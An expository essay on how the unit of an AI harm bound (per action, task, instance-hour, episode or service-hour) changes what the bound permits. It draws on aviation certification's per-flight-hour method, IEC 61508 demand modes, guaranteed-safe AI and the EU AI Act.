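# Choosing the unit for AI harm bounds: per action, per task, per episode or per hour of operation

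## What a harm bound says and why it needs a unit

A harm bound is an upper limit on how often a system may cause harm. Older safety-critical industries use such limits routinely. Aircraft certification, for example, uses a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Researchers and regulators now want something comparable for AI systems, especially for AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing files or moving money. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement, lists quantitative risk bounds among the techniques that might give AI the kind of assurance that jet engines and nuclear reactors have. It also says that present methods cannot support strong assurances about the most advanced models.

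Suppose a developer offers a bound of "one in a million". That could mean one in a million actions, customer requests or hours, and for a busy service these bounds can differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

A few terms make this precise. A *harm event* is an occurrence that the system's safety specification rules out, counted as one event: a payment to the wrong account, say, or the deletion of a customer database. *Exposure* is the amount of operation over which one counts harm events. The *unit* is the thing one of which makes up one unit of exposure, such as an action, a task or an hour. The *harm rate* is the expected number of harm events divided by the exposure. It follows that

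expected harm events = harm rate × exposure

and a harm bound is a ceiling on the harm rate.

Skydiving gives a simple case. Between 2000 and 2016, 413 people died in about 48.6 million jumps in the United States, a rate of 8.5 deaths per million jumps. Somebody who jumps once takes on a risk of 8.5 in a million. Somebody who jumps 200 times a year takes on about 1.7 in a thousand, every year, at the same rate per jump. (Frequent jumpers are presumably more skilled than average, but the arithmetic is what matters here.)

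The formula holds even if failures come in bunches, because expected values add up whether or not the harm events are independent. It requires only that the rate be a true average over the exposure in question.

### Probability and rate

People often state a bound instead as the probability of at least one harm event in some period. Epidemiologists face the same choice with disease, and they keep the two measures separate. In *Cancer outcomes research*, Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021) define risk as the probability of an event during a specified period, and they insist that anyone who reports a risk must give the period. A rate divides the number of new cases by person-time, the total time that everybody in the population spent at risk. Each person adds to that total only while alive. *The Risk of Cancer Might be Lower Than We Think* likens a rate to the speed of a car. The comparison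 is a good one because a speed gives a distance only when one knows how long the car drove.

For AI, the counterpart of a person-year is the *instance-hour*, which is one hour of operation by one *instance*, or running copy, of the system. An instance stops adding to the exposure when the operator switches it off.

If harm events arrive independently and at a constant rate, a simple formula links the two measures:

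probability of at least one harm event = 1 − e^(−harm rate × exposure)

When the expected number of events is small, it almost equals the probability of at least one event. An expected 0.001 events, for example, gives a probability of 0.0009995. The gap widens as the expected number grows. Two expected events a year give an 86% chance of at least one, and ten give 99.995%. A probability cannot go above 1, so it is nearly the same for a service that causes ten harms a year as for one that causes a hundred.

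The expected number of harm events can also be high when the chance of any harm is low. If 1,000 instances depend on one model, and a faulty update makes every one of them cause harm on the same day once in 500 years on average, the expected number of harm events is 2 a year, but the chance of any in a given year is only 0.2%. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) centre their analysis of AI agents in finance on such shared failures, because adding more agents does not dilute a fault in the model they share.

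When the first event would be an irreversible disaster, it is natural to limit the probability that it happens within a stated period. For recoverable harms that repeat, a rate is more informative because it also includes events after the first.

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula from banking but leave out its time period. In banking, expected loss is the probability that a borrower defaults, times the share of the loan lost, times the size of the loan, and regulation conventionally takes the default probability over one year. Nagaraj and Lee's version for a single agent multiplies the probability of harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the extent of what the agent can affect. That probability needs its own period or count before the product can be compared with a yearly budget.

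### Does guaranteed-safe AI fix a unit?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a prominent proposal for putting quantitative bounds on AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a family of approaches that combine three components to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The first two are mathematical descriptions: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification of which effects are acceptable. The third, a verifier, produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens requests for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to produce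 pathogens, and the system has to verify for each sequence that the risk stays below a conservative bound.

In the DNA example the unit is one sequence, but the general definition doesn't specify a unit. It requires that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, that the verifier give a quantitative guarantee, and that the world model cover all relevant future effects. In the formal version, the specification is a function that takes a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible set. The definition doesn't set a time horizon either, so a value of 0.999999 could refer to one action, one working day or the whole life of the system.

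This is not exactly an error, because the framework has to cover code translation, cars and household robots, and whoever writes a particular specification can build the horizon into it. But the definition does not require them to, so two systems that both carry a guarantee of 0.999999 may allow very different amounts of harm.

Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues do use units. They suggest that society could limit how many adverse events of a given size occur per year, they discuss a self-driving car's failures per mile, and they compare the share of bridges that collapsed per decade in the 1870s with the share after engineers understood bridges better. They also propose deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again.

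A footnote in the paper shows why the horizon matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε fixed at one in a million, that guarantee is 99.9% over 1,000 steps, 37% over a million and about 0.005% over ten million.

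*AI Harness* (2026), a paper on certifying agents together with their surrounding software, makes the same point with weaker assumptions. It adds up the probabilities that the guarantee's assumptions fail at each step, without assuming the errors are independent, and describes the result as a finite-horizon claim. A constant non-zero failure probability per step, however small, does not by itself support a guarantee over unlimited time.

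### One in a million, for one service

Consider a company that runs 1,000 instances of an AI agent round the clock. Each instance completes 3 *tasks* an hour, a task being one piece of work from request to result. Each task takes 200 *actions*, an action being one operation with an effect outside the model, such as a call to a payment system. The company resets every instance after 8 hours, so an *episode*, the continuous run between two resets, lasts 8 hours. (Real systems make it harder to decide what exactly counts as an action or an hour, but these definitions are enough for the arithmetic.)

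A year has 8,760 hours, so the service runs for 8.76 million instance-hours, or 8,760 *service-hours*, where a service-hour is one clock hour of all instances running together. The table assumes a system that causes harm at the maximum rate allowed, one harm event per million units.

| Unit of the bound | Exposure in a year | Expected harm events a year | On average, one event every |
|---|---|---|---|
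| Action | 5,256,000,000 | 5,256 | 100 minutes |
| Task | 26,280,000 | 26 | 2 weeks |
| Instance-hour | 8,760,000 | 8.8 | 6 weeks |
| Episode | 1,095,000 | 1.1 | 11 months |
| Service-hour | 8,760 | 0.009 | 114 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 600,000, the number of actions the whole service takes in an hour. A rate of 5,256 harm events a year may be tolerable if each is a misfiled email. But if each is a payment to the wrong account, the company would be making about 14 such payments a day and could still truthfully advertise a bound of one in a million.

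The action is still a usable unit. A company that wants to hold the service to one expected harm event in ten years can set a limit of 1.9 events per hundred billion actions or 1.1 per hundred thousand service-hours. At the service's present size and speed, these limits are equivalent. Problems arise when somebody chooses the number before the unit, or quotes the number without its unit.

Recent work on AI agents has not settled on one unit. *CORA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a mobile phone's interface, counts by the step. A guard gives each action the agent proposes a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. *CORA* limits the expected share of all steps, including blocked ones, on which the action is harmful and the guard lets it through. If an operator set the limit at 1%, to take an illustrative figure, the guard could let through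 an average of two harmful actions in a 200-step task.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, bound the probability that an agent violates a policy. Their bound allows for unreliable checks, such as a detector of personal information that fails with some probability on each invocation, and it holds whatever the correlations between the checks. To convert such a probability into harm events per year, an operator also needs to know how much operation it covers and how often the service repeats that amount of operation.

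*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes risk budgets for AI regulation, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified time horizon. The horizon supplies most of the unit a bound needs, but it doesn't fix the total exposure when a system runs as many instances. Over a year, 1,000 instances have 1,000 times the exposure of one.

### "This interaction" and "some interaction this year"

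In the European Union, the choice of unit can affect a company's legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, the main EU law on AI, risk has two components: how severe a harm would be, and "the probability of an occurrence of harm". The definition doesn't specify a period or a count. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines what "probability" could mean there, starting with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days. It may also mean that the chance of rain is 40% at any given moment of the day, in which case it will almost certainly rain before the day is over.

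They then apply the distinction to AI. The probability that one particular interaction causes harm is low in most cases. The probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over all the system's users and over time. In the example service, where each interaction is a task and the harm rate is one in a million, the probability is 0.000001 for a single interaction and above 0.99999999 for the year if the tasks fail independently. Both figures are correct, and a lawyer could defend either as "the probability of an occurrence of harm".

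Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will choose whichever reading suits them, which they call "risk hacking". The worry has a legal basis, because the Act presumes that systems for certain listed uses are high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets a provider take its own system out of that class if the system poses no significant risk of harm. As Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act, severity is assessed first, and a low probability can then move a system to a lighter class. A provider that calculates probability per interaction will almost always find a low one.

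Counting by the year can understate expected risk under the formula they discuss, which multiplies each possible event's probability by its severity and sums over events. If each harm costs €10,000 and the service causes about 26 harms a year on average, the expected yearly cost is about €263,000. But the probability that some interaction causes harm this year is practically 1, and multiplying it by the cost of one harm gives only €10,000. The yearly probability doesn't reflect how many harms occur, so the result is too low unless the severity term grows with the number of harms. Using the expected number of harm events per year avoids the problem.

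Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations, since no single one is canonical. That seems right, but the estimates are of little use to an outsider unless the provider also discloses the exposure, which here is 26 million tasks a year. A regulator can then convert the harm rate per interaction into expected harm per year and check whether the provider's numbers agree.

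## Counting by the hour: how aviation does it and where that fails

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour is the best-known harm bound with a stated unit. Regulators publish the reasoning behind it and a method for calculating whether an aircraft meets it, so we can examine in detail where an hourly unit works well and where it fails.

### Where one in a billion comes from

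The number goes back to Concorde, according to an appendix in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In this advisory circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that Concorde should have less than one severe accident from such hazards per 10 million flight hours.

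Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against that total proved onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 system-related ways of ending in catastrophe, and it gave each of them an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA took over the approach in 1982, and the figure has not changed since.

So two of the three inputs are rough estimates, and the third is a convenient assumption. The limit also applies to each *failure condition* separately. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures, that affects the aircraft or people. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer three catastrophes per 10 million hours. That is three times the British total, yet all 300 conditions would pass. Copying the method for AI would create the same problem.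 A developer could double the harm that a payment agent is allowed to cause by splitting "payment to the wrong account" into two types of harm event, each with its own limit.

### The number alone is not enough

The FAA sets looser limits for milder failures. A *major* failure condition, which may cause physical distress or some injuries, can have a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for a *hazardous* one, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people. Only *catastrophic* ones, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, have a limit of 10⁻⁹. The regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", meaning that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. The numbers come from guidance on how to interpret the regulation. Since data on component failures are imprecise, a calculated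 value up to three times the limit may still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

According to the FAA, the figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and meeting 10⁻⁹ does not by itself show compliance. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculation that it is extremely improbable. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is, and several failures count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent.

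The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by pilots and maintenance staff. Manufacturers cannot test complex systems exhaustively, so for mistakes in their design the FAA accepts *development assurance* instead of a probability. Development assurance is a set of planned activities for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation.

That last point limits how far the 10⁻⁹ figure applies to AI. A language model's harmful actions look more like design errors than like a valve wearing out, and all copies of a model share the same errors. Aviation handles such errors mainly through development assurance and the rule on single failures. An AI developer who borrows only the 10⁻⁹ figure leaves out the parts of aviation's system that address the most similar problem.

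### The four-step calculation

Manufacturers compare the limit with what regulators call the "average probability per flight hour". The FAA defines this as the predicted number of times the failure condition occurs over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total operating hours. It is a harm rate in the sense of the previous section, with flight hours as the exposure. No flight test could measure a rate this low, so manufacturers calculate it from component failure rates. The calculation treats an aircraft's life as a series of average flights and has four steps.

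1. *Determine the average flight.* Its length is the fleet's total flight hours divided by its total flights. The manufacturer also estimates how long each phase lasts, from takeoff to landing.
2. *Calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight.* This takes in every combination of failures that could produce it. Failure rates may differ between phases. For a single component that works at the start of the flight, the probability of failure is 1 − e^(−sum of failure rate × duration over all phases).
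3. *Average the probability over all flights.* Flights can differ, even if they all have the same length, because a hidden fault may persist from one flight to the next.
4. *Divide by the length of the average flight.*

In one line, with P₁ to P_N for the probabilities on N successive flights and T for the flight's length in hours:

average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / (N × T)

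Suppose a system has a main channel and a backup, and a catastrophe occurs if the main channel fails when the backup has already failed. Each fails once per million hours on average, flights last 2.5 hours, and a failed backup is discovered only at inspections, which take place every 1,000 flight hours. The main channel fails on 2.5 flights in a million. The chance that the backup has already failed rises from almost zero after an inspection to one in a thousand just before the next, averaging about one in two thousand. Multiplying the two gives an average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per flight, and dividing by 2.5 hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the limit of 10⁻⁹. If inspections took place every 5,000 hours, the average would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which exceeds it.

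However, the average hides the risk on the one flight in two thousand that takes off with a dead backup. On that flight, one more failure would be catastrophic, and the hazard is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit. American and European rules therefore limit such cases separately. The European text, *CS-25 Amendment 24* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires catastrophe to be "remote" even after the hidden failure has happened, which means about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. It also requires the combined probability of the hidden failures to be at most one in a thousand. The example passes both tests, though it is exactly at the second limit.

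Averaging can also mislead when flights vary in length. Suppose a catastrophe requires two components to fail on the same flight, each fails once per 100,000 hours, and the crew checks both before takeoff. The chance of a catastrophe on a flight then grows with the square of the flight's length. If half the flights last 2 hours and half last 10, the average flight lasts 6 hours, and a calculation based on that average gives 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Calculating the two kinds of flight separately gives 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 44% higher. The FAA asks for a better model of the average flight where the difference is significant, and gives the example of a slow leak that becomes critical only on a long flight. For twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any airport, it uses the longest permitted flight and diversion instead of the average.

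### Why hours?

*Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, explains why aviation counts risk by the flight hour. The basic measure of risk in transport is deaths per passenger-mile. If a catastrophe kills everybody on board, deaths and passenger-miles are both proportional to the number of passengers per aircraft, so that number cancels, leaving catastrophes per aircraft-mile. Large airliners all cruise at about 550 miles an hour, so flight hours are a good substitute for miles.

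The limit then follows from a benchmark of 10 million flight hours, over which each system's chance of causing a catastrophe should be less than 1 in 100. This is the British budget again, one accident per 10 million hours shared among 100 failure conditions. Aircraft with an average flight of T hours make 10 million / T flights in that time. If P is the average probability of catastrophe on one flight, the requirement is

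(10⁷ / T) × P < 10⁻², which is the same as P / T < 10⁻⁹

Dividing by the length of the flight puts long-haul and short-haul aircraft on an equal footing. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a system is allowed a risk of 10⁻⁸ on a 10-hour flight and 2 × 10⁻⁹ on a 2-hour flight, and passengers on both run the same risk per mile.

The hour is therefore a stand-in, and it works because airliners fly at similar speeds. AI agents have no common speed, so one instance may take ten times as many actions in an hour as another.

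### Thirty risky minutes

The hour works less well as a unit for a hazard that arises in only one part of the flight. MathPages compares a system with a hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour throughout the flight with one that has a hazard of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes and none afterward. The *at-risk time*, the period during which a failure can have the effect in question, is the whole flight for the first system and half an hour for the second.

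On a 10-hour flight the two systems are equally dangerous, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each. On a 2-hour flight the steady system's probability falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the takeoff system's stays at 10⁻⁸ because the flight still includes the risky half-hour. Aircraft on 2-hour flights also take off five times as often for the same number of flight hours.

| | 10-hour flights | 2-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
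| Flights in 10 million flight hours | 1 million | 5 million |
| Expected catastrophes in that time, steady system | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected catastrophes in that time, takeoff system | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Takeoff system per flight hour, four-step method | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Takeoff system per flight hour, FAA's one-hour rule | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |

By the four-step method, the same takeoff system just meets the limit on the long-haul aircraft and exceeds it on the short-haul one. Anyone who certified it for long flights, then moved it to a short-haul fleet and still quoted 10⁻⁹ per hour, would understate the risk by a factor of five.

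The last row of the table comes from a special rule in the FAA circular. If a failure condition arises only in certain phases of flight, the manufacturer should calculate a probability per flight and "divide the per flight probability by one hour" to get a probability per flight hour, rather than average the risk over the whole flight. Under this rule, the takeoff system's failure probability is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on both aircraft, so it fails on both, even with the allowance of a factor of three.

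### The dispute over the one-hour rule

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the rule is a mistake, based on a misunderstanding of why the calculation divides by flight length. Its author says he helped to write the latest update of ARP 4761, the industry's handbook of safety-assessment methods. The division is meant to make aircraft with different flight lengths comparable in deaths per passenger-mile, not to turn a probability into a failure rate. A passenger's risk on a given flight is therefore the same whether the danger is spread over ten hours or packed into thirty minutes, and the four-step method already accounts for it.

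He also gives a history of the rule. The FAA's circulars of 1982 and 1988 each contained one vague sentence that made some exception to dividing by flight length. In 2002 a committee of regulators and industry experts dropped the sentence from its draft, known as the "Arsenal" draft, and European regulators adopted that version. The FAA restored the exception in its 2022 draft and kept it in 2024, so by his account the United States and Europe use different calculations.

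If so, a manufacturer that wants approval on both sides of the Atlantic may get different results for the same system. On the long-haul aircraft in the table, the takeoff system would pass in Europe and fail in the United States.

MathPages says that EASA's guidance on system safety, AMC 25.1309, contains the four-step calculation without the one-hour exception. EASA's guidance on flight controls, a different document reissued in the 2020 amendment, says that failure rates are typically expressed as an average probability per flight hour, but it makes separate provision for failure conditions tied to a flight condition that arises only once. Its definitions apply to flight controls and don't automatically carry over to other guidance, so they don't refute MathPages. They do suggest that European regulators also see a problem with using hours for hazards of this kind.

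The FAA's side of the argument is harder to find. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that accompanied the circular, lists close alignment with Europe as an aim, and almost all the organisations that commented had asked for more of it. But this alignment concerns the regulation's wording, and the one-hour rule is in the guidance. Two industry associations asked the FAA for a file with its answers to every comment. The FAA refused because the final rule, it said, discussed the comments in detail and many no longer applied. According to MathPages, several commenters had objected to the one-hour rule, and the FAA never answered them in substance.

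The one-hour rule can be defended, though. A takeoff is equally risky whether the flight that follows lasts two hours or ten, and a manufacturer arguably should not get a weaker limit for the takeoff system by selling the aircraft to long-haul airlines. The rule sets the limit for such a hazard at 10⁻⁹ per flight for every manufacturer.

If the aim is to limit deaths per passenger-mile, the arithmetic in MathPages is right. The choice of one hour has no basis in how aircraft fly, and dividing by it amounts to assuming that an aircraft takes off once per flight hour. The long-haul aircraft in the example takes off once every ten flight hours and the short-haul aircraft once every two, so the rule overstates their risk tenfold and twofold. For an aircraft with an average flight of 30 minutes, it would understate the risk by half.

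Dividing by the at-risk time would be worse. Suppose a fault matters only during the five seconds around touchdown and has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by five seconds gives 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a very safe system would exceed a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour by a factor of 700.

The FAA could reasonably want to limit the risk of each takeoff as well as the risk of each mile. If so, a per-flight limit would be clearer than one that looks like an hourly rate but is not. The circular says that the requirement applies per flight in these cases, and only the conversion causes confusion. Because the circular is not binding, manufacturers can propose another method, and MathPages advises them to use the older calculation.

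### Faults that persist

The MathPages article also objects to what the calculation counts when a fault stays hidden. Suppose a hidden condition that leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If they find it after 10,000 flights each time, the fleet makes 70,000. The condition arises equally often in both cases, but the danger is a thousand times greater in the second.

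The method in the 2002 draft counts the flights on which the condition is present. The FAA's published formula for hidden faults seems to count how often the condition begins. It divides the probability that the component has failed by the end of a flight by the number of flights, without first adding up the probabilities for all the flights. MathPages calls the formula incoherent because it does not specify which flight's probability to use. The formula makes sense if that flight is the last one before the inspection, but the result is then the chance that the fault begins on a given flight.

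The two ways of counting can give very different results. For the backup in the earlier example, the chance of a new failure is 2.5 in a million per flight, but the chance that the backup is dead on a given flight averages one in two thousand, which is 200 times higher. Counting onsets suits faults that do their damage at once, but it leaves out most of the risk from a fault that exposes people to danger until somebody repairs it, so the calculation for that kind of fault has to include the time spent with it.

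An AI service can have such faults too. If the component that checks an agent's actions silently stops working, that single failure may lead to thousands of unchecked actions before anybody notices.

### Let the unit follow the hazard

The FAA already follows this principle in its tables of standard probabilities for safety calculations. Strong crosswinds on takeoff or landing, rejected takeoffs and aborted landings have a probability per flight, because takeoff and landing each happen about once a flight. Severe gusts have a probability per flight hour, because an aircraft meets more weather the longer it flies.

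The tables list some events both per flight and per hour, and these entries show how badly a conversion can go when nobody states the exposure. Dividing the probability per flight by the probability per hour should give the average flight length in the underlying data. The result is 1.7 hours for a lavatory fire, 6.7 hours for flying faster than the maximum operating speed, and 36 minutes for having to dump fuel. The last figure can hardly be right, because fuel dumping mostly concerns long-haul aircraft. The data come from several studies, which may explain part of the spread, but a reader who used these pairs to convert other figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

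For AI, consider again the service with 1,000 instances running round the clock, each reset every 8 hours. Imagine three hazards that each cause 1.1 harm events a year:

- a start-up fault, in which an instance loads the wrong customer's permissions when an episode begins;
- an outside attack, which reaches each instance at a steady rate per hour;
- a double mistake, which does harm only if two separate errors happen in the same episode.

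All three have the same harm rate, 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per instance-hour. Now the company decides to reset its instances every hour. We assume that errors occur at a constant rate and that a reset clears them.

| Hazard | Harm events a year, 8-hour episodes | Harm events a year, 1-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up fault | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Outside attack | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Double mistake | 1.1 | 0.14 |

The start-up fault happens eight times as often per hour because there are eight times as many starts. The double mistake happens one-eighth as often because each episode leaves less time for a second error. Only the outside attack keeps the same hourly rate. A bound of one in a million per episode would have been correct for the start-up fault under both schedules. No single unit works for the double mistake, because its rate per episode also changes, so any bound on it must include the episode length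 for which it holds.

The company can still report one figure for the whole service, as aviation does, if it measures each hazard's rate in its own unit and multiplies it by the expected exposure. For these three hazards, the total rises from 3.3 to 10 harm events a year, while an hourly bound measured before the change would have shown no increase.

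## Counting by the demand: the two measures in IEC 61508

An hourly rate suits equipment that runs continuously, like a jet engine. It is less useful for a fire alarm, which has to sound when there is a fire. For such equipment, safety engineers count by the *demand*, an occasion on which a protective function has to act.

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It has a rule for when to count by the demand and when by the hour. The rule matters for AI because many agents work behind a guard that can block the actions they propose. Like a fire alarm, a guard has to act only when something goes wrong.

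### Three modes and two measures

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into three modes. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a testing company's guide, gives the definitions in the current edition:

- In *low demand mode*, the function acts only on demand, and demands come at most once a year.
- In *high demand mode*, it also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year.
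- In *continuous mode*, it keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

Intertek's example of low demand is a household smoke alarm. The sensor works day and night, but a demand arises only when there is smoke, so a function can run all year without a demand. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces an IEC explanation, gives furnace burner control and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples of continuous mode. When such a function fails dangerously, a hazard follows unless something else prevents it.

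The measure for low demand mode is PFDavg, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anybody, such as a safety valve that has stuck shut. Nothing happens when the valve sticks, so the fault can stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define PFDavg as the probability that the function is in a failed state, averaged over the time between two tests. If a single device has a constant dangerous failure rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of length T, that probability climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. The average is therefore

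PFDavg ≈ λT / 2

The figure of one flight in two thousand for the dead backup channel in the aviation example follows from the same formula.

High demand and continuous mode share the other measure, PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. (The P is left over from an older name, "probability of dangerous failure per hour".) Lundteigen and Rausand explain why the standard uses two measures. If a function is rarely needed, its failure does no harm unless a demand arrives, so the standard measures the probability that the function will be in a failed state at that moment. Almost any dangerous failure of a function that is needed all the time can lead straight to harm, so there the standard measures how often such failures occur.

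### The integrity levels and the 10,000-hour link

The standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding. Each level has one band for PFDavg and another for PFH. A value on the boundary between two bands belongs to the lower level.

| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
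| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In every row, the PFDavg figures are 10,000 times the PFH figures. A function with a PFDavg of 10⁻² that faces one demand every 10,000 hours lets through an average of one hazardous event per million hours, which equals the corresponding PFH limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, a post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that the two measures give the same result at this demand rate. Ten thousand hours is about 14 months, which the standard rounds to a year for its dividing line.

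The columns diverge quickly away from that point. In the post's example, a machine needs its safety function once an hour. At the worst PFDavg that each level permits, a SIL 1 function would let through a hazardous event every 10 hours, a SIL 2 function every 100 hours and a SIL 3 function every 1,000 hours. Those rates would be unacceptable, so the standard doesn't use PFDavg for functions with such frequent demands.

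For a low-demand function, the level alone does not limit harm. A SIL 2 function with one demand a century lets through a hundredth as many events as the same function with one demand a year. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) write in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* that PFDavg cannot serve as an acceptance criterion unless the expected demand rate is also specified. A developer who advertises that a guard "stops 99.9% of dangerous actions" has also left out the demand rate, which here is how often dangerous actions reach the guard.

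### From demands to harm events

Safety engineers call the rate of harm events the *hazardous event frequency*. For a function in low demand mode, the formula is

hazardous event frequency = demand rate × PFDavg

Over a long period of operation, the expected number of demands is the demand rate times the length of the period. If demands arrive independently of the function's state, the probability that the function has failed when each one arrives is PFDavg. The expected number of events is therefore the expected number of demands times PFDavg. Dividing by the length of the period gives the event frequency, which is the demand rate times PFDavg.

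King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows that the formula gives impossible results when demands are frequent. King takes a safety function that fails dangerously once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and is tested every year. Its PFDavg is 0.04 × 1 / 2 = 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the formula gives 0.002 events a year, or one in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, it gives two events a year. King objects that a function that fails once in 25 years cannot cause an accident every six months.

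He replaces the formula with a curve from the chemical-safety engineer Trevor Kletz, where D is the demand rate:

hazardous event frequency = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

The function fails λ times a year, and each fault lasts T/2 on average before a test finds it. The bracket is the probability that at least one demand arrives in that time. Using the average duration for every fault overstates the result by at most about 15%. When demands are rare, the bracket is close to DT/2 and the curve reduces to the simple formula. When demands are frequent, one is almost certain to arrive before the next test, so the bracket approaches 1 and the event frequency levels off at λ.

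| Demands a year | Events a year, simple formula | Events a year, Kletz's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.040 |

The curve counts at most one event per failure. That is usually right for a chemical plant, because the first event is an explosion or a burst vessel, after which the plant stops and somebody repairs the fault. If nobody notices the first event, though, the fault lasts until the next test, half a year later on average, and at 100 demands a year it lets through about 50 events. One such run every 25 years averages two events a year, the same rate as the simple formula gives.

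So the ceiling holds only if the first event reveals the fault and the system stops until someone repairs it. Eisinger and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated a system with two redundant channels. The event rate levelled off at high demand rates when the system went offline for repair after both channels had failed, but it kept rising with the demand rate when the system stayed in use during the repair.

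An AI service can easily be in the second situation. If an agent pays the wrong account, weeks may pass before anybody complains, while the agent keeps working.

### A disputed dividing line

Several reliability researchers have criticised the line at one demand a year. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary", and *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) calls it "not easy to justify".

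Kletz's curve shows what is wrong with it. The simple formula works as long as D × T, the expected number of demands between two tests, is well below 1, so the demand rate alone cannot settle which measure is right. Take two functions:

- One faces two demands a year and has a test every month. It is in high demand mode, although the simple formula is only about 4% above the curve.
- The other faces one demand a year and has a test every five years. It is in low demand mode, although the simple formula gives two and a half times the rate at which the function fails.

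The 1998 edition of the standard also compared the demand rate with twice the test frequency, and this criterion would have put the second function in high demand mode. The current definition omits it.

Hokstad proposes a more general formula for PFDavg that accounts for each demand also serving as a test. For both low and high demand, he would use either this PFDavg or the hazard rate, which is the rate at which demands occur while the function is failed. He would keep PFH mainly for continuous mode. This seems better, because the hazard rate is what people care about and it doesn't jump when a function crosses the standard's cutoff between low and high demand.

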